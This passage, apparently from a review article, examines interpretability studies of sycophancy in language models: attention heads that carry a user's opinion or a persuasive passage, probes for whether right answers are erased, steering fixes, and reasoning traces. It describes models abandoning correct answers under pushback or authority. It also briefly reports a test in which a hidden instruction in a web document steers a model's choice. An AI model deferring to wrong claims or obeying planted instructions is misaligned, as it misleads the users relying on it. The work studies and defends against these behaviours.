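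The opinion heads don't depend on a shared word. Chen and colleagues also tested whether these heads are ordinary induction heads, which copy from repeated text. They fed each model random sequences of 50 tokens, repeated once, and scored every head on whether it attended to the right earlier token and whether it raised that token's logit. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both scores, and none of them was an opinion head. In Mistral and Gemma, a few opinion heads had the attention pattern of an induction head but didn't copy.

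If opinion heads don't copy the wrong answer, they may supply a pointer to it, such as "the option the user prefers", which later heads then look up. To test this, the researchers moved a head's output from one TriviaQA question to an unrelated one. If the output contained the wrong answer, it should make that answer more likely in the new prompt. A pointer should have little effect there, because the new prompt doesn't contain the option it refers to. Retrieval heads had a substantial effect on the wrong answer's log probability, and opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. This supports the pointer explanation, but opinion heads act earlier, so later layers could also have diluted any answer content they carried.

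### "Are you sure?"

Users often push back without proposing an alternative. Chen and colleagues tested this by replying to right answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama abandoned its answer on 38.6% of questions, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which was only 12 questions, too few to study.

When the user pushed back, only four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user named a wrong answer. The researchers conclude that the model uses a largely different set of heads under pushback. But four is about twenty times the overlap expected by chance, so the two mechanisms share some heads.

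Replacing the outputs of the heads specific to pushback with their outputs from the first turn helps restore the right answer after "Are you sure?", but has the opposite effect when the user proposes an answer. Probes could identify the model's original right answer from several of these heads in the second turn. Because "Are you sure?" contains no wrong answer for the heads to carry, Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress the right one.

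The patching shows that these heads contribute to the switch, and the probes show that some of them carry information about the right answer, but neither shows that the heads lower that answer's logit. A probe can identify an answer equally well whether a head adds it to the residual stream or subtracts it. The first answer is also written in the conversation, so any head that attends to it will contain a trace of it, whether or not the head lowers its logit. Direct logit attribution could show the sign of each head's contribution, and ablating the heads could show whether the right answer returns without activations from a clean run. Chen and colleagues report neither test for these heads.

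The heads act before the layer where letters normally become readable. So if they do suppress the right answer, they may do it by steering the second retrieval away from the earlier answer, rather than by removing an answer that had formed again at the new position.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) studied the same kind of pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the models answered in their own words. The researchers trained probes to distinguish conversations where the model gave up a right answer from those where it kept it. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. That accuracy may partly reflect wording, because the example conversations include the model's second reply, and replies that give in tend to open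 with an apology.

They then used the probes for steering. For each chosen component, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations, with the sign that should reduce sycophancy. These are the percentages of right first answers that became wrong after the pushback:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
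| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models, but only the Llama result is convincing. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean Gemma went from losing 35 of 86 right answers to losing 31 of 90, a change well within chance. By the same calculation, Llama went from losing 44 of 85 to losing 21 of 84. Steering in a random direction also produced about a third of Llama's improvement, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the heads in any direction. On MMLU questions, the steered Llama lost 58.8% of its right answers, slightly more than the 58.3% it lost with the written instruction alone.

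In Gemma, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, while those with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. Genadi and colleagues treat this pattern as a correlation. The pattern fits the finding that pushback acts through attention, but it doesn't show whether the right answer forms again before the model switches away from it.

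### Heads that copy the option they attend to

A persuasive passage gives the model arguments as well as an opinion. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 489 four-option factual questions. Each question had nine passages arguing for the same wrong answer, using logic, appeals to credibility or emotion. The passage appeared between the question and the options. On questions that the models answered correctly without a passage, the passages led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma-3-12B, 47% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for Qwen3-4B and 63% for OLMo-2-7B.

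The researchers ran the model with a neutral sentence in place of the passage, then patched each head's output at the last position from that run into the original one. In Llama, patching head 24 of layer 17 raised the right answer's probability by an average of 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next-best head. Sun and colleagues call such heads decision heads. Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins in the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model.

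A decision head's output falls into four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeds, the output moves from the right option's cluster to a wrong option's cluster, not to a point between them. The researchers saw little sign of the four options in the residual stream just before the head. That would again suggest biased retrieval, but they checked only the three directions in which the head's output varies most, so they would have missed an answer stored along other directions.

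To see whether the head works out the answer or merely copies it, they restored only its attention weights and left everything it copies unchanged. These are the resulting gains in the right answer's probability, in percentage points:

| Model | Decision head | Whole output restored | Only attention restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | layer 17, head 24 | 47.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | layer 29, head 11 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
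| OLMo-2-7B | layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 24, head 29 | 28.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 24, head 31 | 36.0 | 28.2 |

Attention alone accounts for between 71% and 89% of each head's effect. Persuasion therefore works mostly by changing which option the head copies.

### A single number that directs attention

An attention head gives each earlier position a score by combining two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Higher scores receive exponentially more attention. Sun and colleagues found that one direction on each side approximates the scores of a decision head reasonably well:

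score of position j ≈ (u_q · r_q) × c × (u_k · r_j)

Here r_q is the residual stream at the last position, r_j is the residual stream at position j, u_q and u_k are fixed directions, and c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the last factor determines which option gets the most attention. Sun and colleagues call it the option-routing feature.

Suppose the first two factors multiply to 4, and the feature is 1.0 at the right option and 0.5 at the wrong one. The scores are then 4 and 2, so the right option receives about 7.4 (e^2) times as much attention as the wrong one. If the passage raises the wrong option's feature to 1.5, its score becomes 6, and it receives 7.4 times as much attention as the right option. The head now copies mostly from the wrong option, even though the right option's feature hasn't changed.

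When the researchers set this feature directly, they could push the models towards any option. On the factual questions, a push of eight standard deviations made Llama choose the intended option 56% of the time and Qwen 90%, compared with 25% by chance. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect. The feature clearly influences the choice, but eight standard deviations is a very large push, and it still failed almost half the time in Llama.

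Earlier heads change the feature by copying information from the passage to the positions of the options. To locate them, Sun and colleagues replaced the wrong answer's name in the passage with a vague phrase, such as "a person" for Christopher Columbus, and patched heads between the two versions. Patching eight heads from the named version into the vague one reproduced 72% of the name's effect in Llama and 66% in OLMo, but only 32% in Qwen and 12% in Gemma. This earlier step is therefore less fully explained than the decision heads.

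Passages can cause wrong answers without using the name itself. When they used a description instead, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, they still produced wrong answers in 21% to 39% of cases, and the same decision heads had the largest effect. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result for opinions that only describe an option.

The two teams locate the misleading signal in different places. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads write to the last position, which supplies the query. Sun and colleagues' earlier heads write to the options, which supply the keys, and in their approximation the last position can't determine which option the model chooses. Prompt order may explain the difference. An opinion given in a second turn can't change the options' internal states because it comes after them, whereas a passage placed before the options can. A model may well use either route,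 depending on the prompt, but neither team tested this.

### A small repair and its cost

Sun and colleagues used these findings to design a repair. They left the model's weights alone and added a small trained correction to the keys of its decision heads:

new key = W_K h + B(Aᵀh)

W_K is the head's original key matrix and h is the vector it acts on. Aᵀ extracts two numbers from h, and B turns them into a change in the key. The correction is "low-rank" because it can change the key along only two directions. Training rewarded the right answer when the prompt contained a misleading passage, and penalised changes to the model's answers when it didn't.

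They trained a separate correction for a second task, in which the model had to choose the best of four web documents for a search query. One document contained a hidden instruction telling the model to prefer it. The table gives results on held-out questions, in percent:

| Model | Right answers despite a misleading passage | Answers kept when there is no passage | Document with the instruction chosen | Choices kept when there is no instruction |
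|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.7 → 75.1 | 95.2 | 83.7 → 36.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.6 → 79.9 | 95.7 | 51.6 → 22.9 | 82.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.8 → 90.1 | 96.4 | 47.1 → 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4 → 75.1 | 95.2 | 51.6 → 19.6 | 79.1 |

On the factual questions, the repair helps a good deal and appears to lose few answers. It also works on kinds of persuasion it wasn't trained on. When trained on two of the three kinds of passage, it raised accuracy on the third by 8.5 to 45.2 points. However, the percentages of answers kept imply a test set of only 28 to 47 questions per model, so a loss of about 4% or 5% means one or two questions.

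The side effect is much larger for the web documents, where between 18% and 32% of the models' choices changed even when no document contained an instruction. The researchers accepted some of this when they chose the version that best resisted the instruction among those that kept at least 75% of the original choices on validation data.

Every passage in the factual task supports a wrong answer, so the results don't show whether a repaired model still accepts a passage that is right. It might not, because decision heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues gave the models questions that the context left open, then added the missing information. When they copied the output of Llama's head 24 from the run with this information to the run without it, the model switched to the answer that the evidence supported in 44.6% of cases. No other head in Llama had a larger effect.

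### Copying from examples and recalling facts

False induction heads resemble decision heads in that both copy what they attend to. False induction heads copy the labels of similar items in a prompt with mislabelled examples, and decision heads copy an option in a multiple-choice question. Opinion heads seem to do something else, but Chen and colleagues' induction test doesn't show how much they differ from false induction heads. The test used exact repeats of random tokens, whereas Halawi and colleagues scored heads on their attention to the labels of items from the same class.

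The two cases differ more clearly in timing. In GPT-J, the lens found right answers more often than chance before the late heads did most of their damage. In Llama, accuracy on the answer letters was still close to chance when the user's opinion began to take effect. False examples are therefore more likely than a user's opinion to override a right answer the model has already reached, although the models and tasks also differ.

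Earlier researchers had studied a simpler conflict, between a fact a model learned in training and a statement in the prompt that contradicts it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 and Pythia models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Some heads raised the logit of the remembered city, and others raised that of the stated one. By rescaling a single head, they could make a model give the stated city 88% of the time. Ortu and colleagues found a similar split in *Competition of Mechanisms*, with one set of heads favouring the fact and another favouring the false statement.

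In these experiments, both answers contribute to the logits and one outweighs the other. This resembles the invented example of the late head more than biased retrieval. The task format may explain the difference. In a multiple-choice question, the model must fetch its answer from the options, so a head that attends to the wrong option never fetches the right one. Without options, the fact comes from the model's weights and the false claim from the prompt, so different components can supply both at once.

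Chen and colleagues tested free-form trivia questions, which are of this second kind. They showed that the same opinion heads matter for these questions, but they published layer-by-layer readings only for multiple-choice ones. When a model answers in its own words, a right answer could therefore still form and then be replaced by a wrong one.

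## Is the right answer erased, or still held but unused?

When a model goes along with a user's wrong answer, it may have lost the right answer or may still hold it without using it. Joswin and colleagues (2026) argue that a hint from an authority erases the right answer inside the model. But Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the user's error and still agree. The two papers measured different things, so both could be partly right.

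### Gone, outweighed or somewhere else

The next token depends on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, the answer position. The right answer may be missing from that state. It may be present but outweighed, as in the invented example of the late head. Or the model may hold it only at earlier positions, such as those of the question and the options, and never bring it to the answer position. Different tests would tell these cases apart:

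| Where the right answer is | Probe at the answer position | Probe at earlier positions | Ablating late components that favour the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Fails | Fails | Right answer stays lost |
| At the answer position, outweighed | Succeeds | May succeed or fail | Right answer returns |
| Only at earlier positions | Fails | Succeeds | Right answer returns only if later heads can still fetch it |

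Researchers would have to train these probes on misled runs, because misleading content may change how the model stores the answer. If the hint is always wrong, they would also have to allow for probes that detect only the hinted letter and learn to rule it out. Guessing among the other three letters gives 33% accuracy instead of 25%.

When a hint comes after the question and the options, as in the prompts of Joswin and colleagues, it can't change the states at those earlier positions, so it can erase the right answer only from later ones.

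### A probe that reads the hinted letter

To test for erasure, Joswin and colleagues trained two kinds of probe at each layer, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to predict the correct letter from the residual stream at the answer position. They trained the probes only on runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one.

In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of both probes fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 on questions where the physician's hint had flipped the answer, but stayed nearly perfect where the model had kept its answer despite the hint. The other two models showed the same pattern, and hints from less senior people affected the probes less. Because the neural network probe failed along with the linear one, the researchers conclude that the hint erases the information rather than just rearranging it.

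An accuracy of 0.05 is too low to show that the right answer has been erased. A probe that found no trace of any answer would still be right about a quarter of the time by chance. A probe that is wrong 95% of the time must be consistently picking up another letter, presumably the hinted one. Joswin and colleagues write that the hinted answer now occupies the subspace that the probe learned to read, but the right answer could still be present in directions outside that subspace.

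Suppose the state at the answer position holds two traces of the answer, a strong one of size 3 that drives the output and a weak one of size 1 that the model doesn't use. Without a hint, both traces point to C, so a probe trained on such runs can add them and give C a score of 4. With a hint for B, the strong trace points to B and the weak one still points to C. The same probe gives B a score of 3 and C a score of 1, so it predicts B. The right answer, C, is still in the state, and a probe trained on hinted runs could find it by ignoring the strong trace. Using a neural network as the probe doesn't solve this, because it would also be trained only on runs in which the two traces agree.

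The way the researchers grouped the questions makes the result even less surprising. The model answered all the flipped questions correctly without the hint. When the model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so a probe can do well by reading the output letter. In the hinted runs, such a probe would be wrong on every flipped question and right on every resisted one. The researchers found almost exactly this pattern, which would appear whether or not the model still held the right answer.

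Joswin and colleagues describe the fall as a drop after the peak layer, which is layer 28 in Gemma. If the probe could read the right letter from hinted runs up to that layer, the letter had formed at the answer position and was later displaced, which would be overriding in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues' patching results make this hard to believe, because in the same model, the last-position state of a plain run held no letter that later layers could use until after layer 27. The 0.9 may instead be the probe's accuracy on these questions without the hint.

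### What the difference vectors add

In the earlier vector tests, adding the change that a hint made to a question's state usually made the model give the hinted letter, but adding the average change rarely did. We can't tell from the first result whether the right answer was erased, because the added vector includes every change the hint made, including any increase for the hinted letter and any decrease for the right one.

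The average vector may fail because the vectors for different questions move the state between different letters. One may move it from C to B, another from A to D and a third from B to C, so averaging them cancels most of the letter-specific changes and leaves whatever all hints have in common. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' interpretation, which is that the hint's effect depends on the content of each question. With four options, there are 12 possible pairs of right and hinted letters. Averaging within each pair would show whether the effect depends on the question or only on the letters.

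Joswin and colleagues also computed a second set of vectors that isolates the speaker's status. They subtracted each question's state under the first-year student's hint from its state under the physician's hint, then added the difference to the question's states under hints from less senior speakers. Accuracy fell towards the level seen with the physician's hint. For the first-year student, the sum is necessarily the physician's state at that layer. The result for the chief resident is more informative because the sum is a new state. It suggests that the effect of higher status carries over from one hint to another on the same question.

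The appendix also reports a finding that sounds more like outweighing than erasing, though it is weak evidence for either account. The researchers defined a "knowledge direction" as the average state on questions the model gets right minus the average state on those it gets wrong. The average effect of each hint was nearly perpendicular to this direction, with a cosine below 0.15 in absolute value at the peak layer. The researchers conclude that authority works through its own subspace and influences the choice of output independently of knowledge. But two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the average vectors had almost no effect on the answers.

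### Heads that respond to false statements

Pandey starts from a simpler situation, where a user asks the model to confirm an answer. If the user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, it may have either failed to detect the mistake or detected it and agreed anyway.

To find out, Pandey compared two tasks built from TriviaQA questions. In one, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model only has to say whether a statement is true or false. Each task had 200 pairs of prompts, one with a right answer and one with a wrong one, and the two tasks used different questions. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output at the last position depended on whether the answer was wrong:

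importance of a head = ‖ W_O (v_wrong − v_right) ‖

v_wrong and v_right are the head's average results on the two kinds of prompt, W_O is the matrix that writes the result into the residual stream, and the double bars denote the vector's length.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 most important for the first task were also among the 15 most important for the second, where chance would give about one. Across 12 open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that also required judging correctness, the two tasks still shared 13 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B, but they shared five when the replacement didn't require it.

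Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The share of wrong opinions the model agreed with rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. General damage to the model therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, and the heads normally help the model disagree with users who are wrong.

A further control addressed the possibility that silencing any heads with a large output would have this effect. Pandey silenced random heads whose output matrices had the same size as those of the shared heads. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model's logits, with positive numbers meaning a shift towards agreeing with the user:

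| Model | Shared heads silenced | Random heads of matching size silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In most of these models the shared heads matter far more than the random ones, but in Mistral the difference is small. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect, reducing agreement by 61 percentage points. That should not happen if the heads only flag false statements. In the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages raised agreement by only about 3 points. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since larger models may have other heads that carry the same signal.

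Qwen3-8B scored 50% on the factual task before and after the intervention, which is what guessing would score on an even mix of true and false statements. Its accuracy could hardly have fallen, so the result doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge. Gemma's 69% is better evidence that knowledge survives the intervention, and so is Qwen2.5-32B's small drop from 68.5% to 67.5%.

However, if the same heads carry the signal that a statement is false in both tasks, silencing them should make Gemma worse at judging statements, yet its accuracy holds steady. Other components may supply the signal when the model is asked directly. Path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another, shows that the same connections affect both tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Across 275 connections, the effects on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993. So the shared heads seem to contribute to judging statements,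 but the model can stay accurate without them.

The evidence for shared heads is also weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Chen and colleagues studied most closely. When heads were ranked by the size of their output, the two tasks shared 21 of their top 32. When Pandey ranked heads by patching, which measures their effect on the answer, the tasks shared only three of their top 15. That is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but the smaller overlap suggests that many heads that respond to false statements in both tasks have little effect on the answer in at least one of them.

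### Truth or the user's opinion?

Chen and colleagues object that these heads probably track whether a statement is true, not what the user thinks. Pandey's selection method supports this. The user gives an opinion in both prompts of a pair, so the subtraction cancels a head's response to an opinion as such and leaves its response to the opinion being wrong. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion itself. The two methods could therefore find different heads in the same model without contradicting each other.

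This objection counts against Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it, but not against the claim that models carry a signal for false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing these heads increased agreement, so they had been reducing it. Something else must make the model agree, plausibly the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in other models.

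The silencing experiment also doesn't fully support the claim that models know they are wrong when they agree. Before the intervention, Gemma-2-2B disagreed with 72% of wrong opinions. Silencing the heads turned many of these disagreements into agreement, which shows that the signal mattered when the model disagreed. But the claim is about the other 28%, where the model agreed from the start. In those cases, the signal may have been present but too weak, or it may have been missing, and an average over all the prompts can't distinguish the two.

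Qwen3-8B gives better evidence because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. Pandey trained a probe to distinguish wrong opinions from right ones, then used it on the true-or-false statements, where it reached an AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 would be chance). The difference in the model's state between right and wrong opinions therefore also separated true statements from false ones, so the model held information that it didn't use when it agreed with users who were wrong. However, since Qwen3-8B had 100% agreement and 50% accuracy on true-or-false questions, it may be giving the same answer to everything in this format. If so, the result is weaker evidence about deference to users.

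Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a right answer that forms and is then overridden. For each layer, Pandey subtracted the average log-odds on trials where the model agreed with the user from the average on trials where it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B, this gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 at the output. In Mistral-7B, it fell from a peak of 6.6 to 3.5, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the output. Pandey interprets the peaks in the smaller models as detection followed by overriding. But a gap between two groups doesn't show which way the agreeing trials leaned in the middle layers. If the log-odds compare disagreeing with agreeing in both groups, overriding should make the gap small in the middle layers, because the two groups would look alike there. Plotting the agreeing trials on their own would show which way they leaned.

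The most important shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to the same places whether the user is right or wrong, mainly punctuation and words such as "Am" and "correct" in the user's question. Since their attention hardly changes, the difference between the two cases must lie in what those positions contain. Earlier layers have apparently already evaluated the claim and stored the result there, and the heads then copy it to the end of the prompt.

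### Knowing that a claim is false

A signal that "Sydney" is wrong does not identify "Canberra" as the right answer. Pandey's tasks require only yes-or-no or true-or-false answers, so they can't show whether the model also holds the right answer. A person may be sure that a film wasn't made in 1990 without knowing when it was made, and a model could be in the same position.

Joswin and colleagues tested only whether a model's state contains the right letter, and Pandey tested only whether it contains a signal that the user's suggestion is false. The right letter could be missing from the answer position while that signal remains. In that case, a probe for the right letter would do poorly and a probe for whether the suggestion is false would do well.

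The two studies could be compared directly because all three models that Joswin and colleagues used are among Pandey's twelve. Researchers could give these models multiple-choice questions with hints that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then train one probe to detect whether the hinted option is true and another to identify the correct letter. If only the first probe succeeds on flipped questions, the model encodes that the hint is wrong but does not hold the correct answer where it is needed to produce the output.

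### Does written reasoning bring the answer back?

Many models now write out their reasoning (chain of thought) before they answer. Each word they write adds a new position where attention heads can draw information from the question again, so a right answer that never reached the first answer position might reach a later one. But the model could also work the answer out afresh, so a right answer that appears later doesn't prove that the model had stored it all along.

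Joswin and colleagues present three examples in which reasoning did not help. In the clearest, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the urine values of a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin. Without a hint, it correctly predicted low pH, low bicarbonate, and raised ammonium and potassium, and chose option A, which lists these values. When a physician suggested option C, it wrote out the same physiology and then chose C, although C lists raised bicarbonate and normal ammonium.

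The medical knowledge wasn't erased here, since the model had just written it down. The model then matched that knowledge to the wrong answer letter. In the other two examples, the reasoning itself changed. Qwen3-8B had correctly diagnosed maple syrup urine disease in a newborn whose nappies smelled of caramel. With a misleading hint, it instead attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, a different metabolic disorder that fit the suggested treatment. Llama-3.1-8B had identified a study as cross-sectional because the question mentioned prevalence. With the hint, it ignored that clue and called the study retrospective because the study used old records. The researchers chose all three examples for being easy to follow and give no rates, so they show that these errors can happen but not how often.

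Feng and colleagues provide rates. They asked six models objective questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, and added a wrong suggestion that came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often each model adopted the suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without one, in percent:

| Model | User's suggestion: direct answer → with reasoning | Professor's suggestion: direct answer → with reasoning |
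|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, often a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to adopt the suggestion. When a user made a suggestion on an objective question, reasoning led Qwen to return to its original answer 332 times and to adopt the suggestion 26 times. Claude returned to its original answer 49 times and adopted the suggestion 159 times. These are old models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

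A model can reject the user's suggestion without recovering the right answer, because it can switch to a third option. With the suggestion in the prompt, Llama did this on 4% of questions when it answered directly and on 31% when it reasoned first. For Gemma, the share rose from 6% to 26%. Feng and colleagues treat these switches as a sign of independent reasoning, but if the original answer was right, any third option is wrong. They don't say how many of the switches started from right answers, so the table overstates, by an unknown amount, how many right answers reasoning saved.

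Feng and colleagues looked for when the model settles on an answer by dividing its reasoning into ten equal parts and using their tuned lens at each one to compare its answers with and without the suggestion. When reasoning had corrected the model, the readings first favoured the suggestion and then moved towards the original answer, and when reasoning had misled it, they moved the other way. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt.

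Sorting the questions by the model's direct answer and its answer after reasoning accounts for part of this pattern. The readings should start near the first answer and end near the second even if nothing notable happens in between. A stronger test would predict the final answer from the readings at the start, without sorting the questions first. The lens also compares answer letters at points where the next word is usually part of a sentence, so the readings there may be a poor guide to the model's preference.

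When a model's written reasoning led it back to its original answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion, according to GPT-4o's labels. When reasoning on objective questions ended with the suggested answer, the most common flaw was that the text supported a different answer, or none, before concluding with the suggested one. The urine example is therefore probably not unusual. Made-up facts and calculation errors, which are closer to the newborn example, were less common.

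### Sentences that commit the model to agreeing

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference ACL, looked for the individual sentences that turn a model towards the user's answer. The researchers tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. Each question came at the end of a conversation in which the user described doubts or a personal stake in the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without this pressure.

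They cut the reasoning after each sentence and let the model finish it 20 times. The importance of sentence k is

importance(k) = accuracy when continuing from before sentence k − accuracy when continuing from after it

If 16 of 20 continuations that start before a sentence are right, and 4 of 20 that start after it are right, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The researchers call a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

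In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates are "tidal waves and sedimentation". The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. For four sentences, the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the user's answer. In the fifth, it brings up the village, and the user's answer becomes more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the user's answer falls from +5.4 to −2.4. In the next sentence, the model writes that earthquakes and volcanoes are "definitely related", but it still ends up agreeing with the user.

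In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement contained at least one anchor. Accuracy must be at least 50% before it can fall by 50 points at an anchor. So at some point in most of these traces, at least half of the continuations reached the right answer, even with the user's suggestion already in the conversation. This is good evidence that the model could still reach the right answer after the suggestion. It doesn't show where the model held that answer, or whether it worked it out again each time.

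Duszenko and colleagues' count of sycophantic anchors is hard to reconcile with their definition, and the labels may be looser than the definition suggests. They report 1,462 anchors in 509 traces, but by their own percentages, at most about 141 traces contained a strong anchor. Those traces would have to average at least ten anchors each, in traces that average about 20 sentences. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it would have to keep recovering between drops of 50 points.

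The researchers also tested whether the prompt alone decides the outcome. They trained probes to detect anchors from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and at the end of the anchor sentence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy rose from 55% at the end of the prompt to 73% at the anchor. The researchers conclude that agreement builds up during reasoning in every model. In the other three models, however, accuracy was already 63% to 68% at the end of the prompt and reached 74% to 78% at the anchor, so more than half of the probes' gain over guessing was present before reasoning began.

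Duszenko and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a wrong answer requires the model to suppress the right one, and that this leaves a trace in its activations. They found that sycophantic anchors, the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a wrong answer, were easier to distinguish from neutral sentences than were sentences that commit it to the right answer. The difference was 13.5 points in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 3 to 6 points in the other models. But wording may explain some of this, since the word "user" appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors. A classifier given only the words of each sentence beat the activation probe in Falcon-H1R-7B, 76% to 67%, and roughly matched it in both Qwen models. The probe was clearly better only in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 92% against 77%. Even there, the probe distinguishes types of sentence and doesn't decode the right answer, so it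 can't show that the model is suppressing that answer.

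## Do right answers also get lost when nothing in the prompt is misleading?

Models also give wrong answers to questions that contain nothing misleading, and in some of these cases researchers have found traces of the right answer in the middle layers. These prompts have no user opinion to agree with and no false example to copy, so whatever favours the wrong answer must come from the model's training or the format of the question. Most of this research is about counting or recalling facts. For both tasks, the evidence that later layers replace a right answer is weaker than the papers' summaries suggest.

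### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appears. Ten different words served as a comparison. The table shows the models' answers, all of which should be 10:

| Model | Ten apples, spaces between | Ten apples, commas between | Ten different words, spaces between |
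|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The appendix contradicts one of these results. It reports that no separator fixes the count in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

To test whether the models had the right count internally, Venkatesh trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of apples from the residual stream at the last position. In the three failing models, the probe explained at least 95% of the variation in the count at the layers where the wrong answer appears. In Llama-3.2-1B, it explained over 99% from the first layer on.

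But the probe's 13 prompts differed only in having between 3 and 15 apples, so each extra apple also made the prompt one token longer. A probe that detected only prompt length would score just as well. Even a model that counts ten apples correctly may be relying on length, since Qwen2.5-3B also answers 10 when the list has nine apples and one banana. Keeping every list at ten words and varying how many are "apple" would separate the count from the length.

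Venkatesh then used the logit lens to see which number led before and after each attention and MLP step. In each failing model, the wrong answer came from a late MLP, between 85% and 93% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in layer 14 of 16 replaces one wrong leading number, 12, with another, 8. The right answer, 10, is among the top five tokens from that layer on, but it doesn't lead at any of the late layers in the published breakdown. The leading number going into layer 14 is 12 at every list length tested, from 7 to 15 apples.

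Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to overriding a right answer. With ten apples, the leading number is 14 after layer 22, 10 after layers 24 and 25, and 14 again after the MLP in layer 26 of 28. But before that MLP, the lens also shows 10 for lists of eleven or twelve apples, and it shows 6 for seven apples and 8 for nine. The model seems to hold a rough count that happens to be right for ten. With seven apples, the same MLP corrects the 6 to 7.

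### What happens without the MLP

If the late MLP overwrites the right count, removing it should bring the count back. Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero in both Llama models. In the larger one, he also tried replacing it with its average over the lists of different words. These are the resulting answers:

| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, MLP zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP averaged |
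|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
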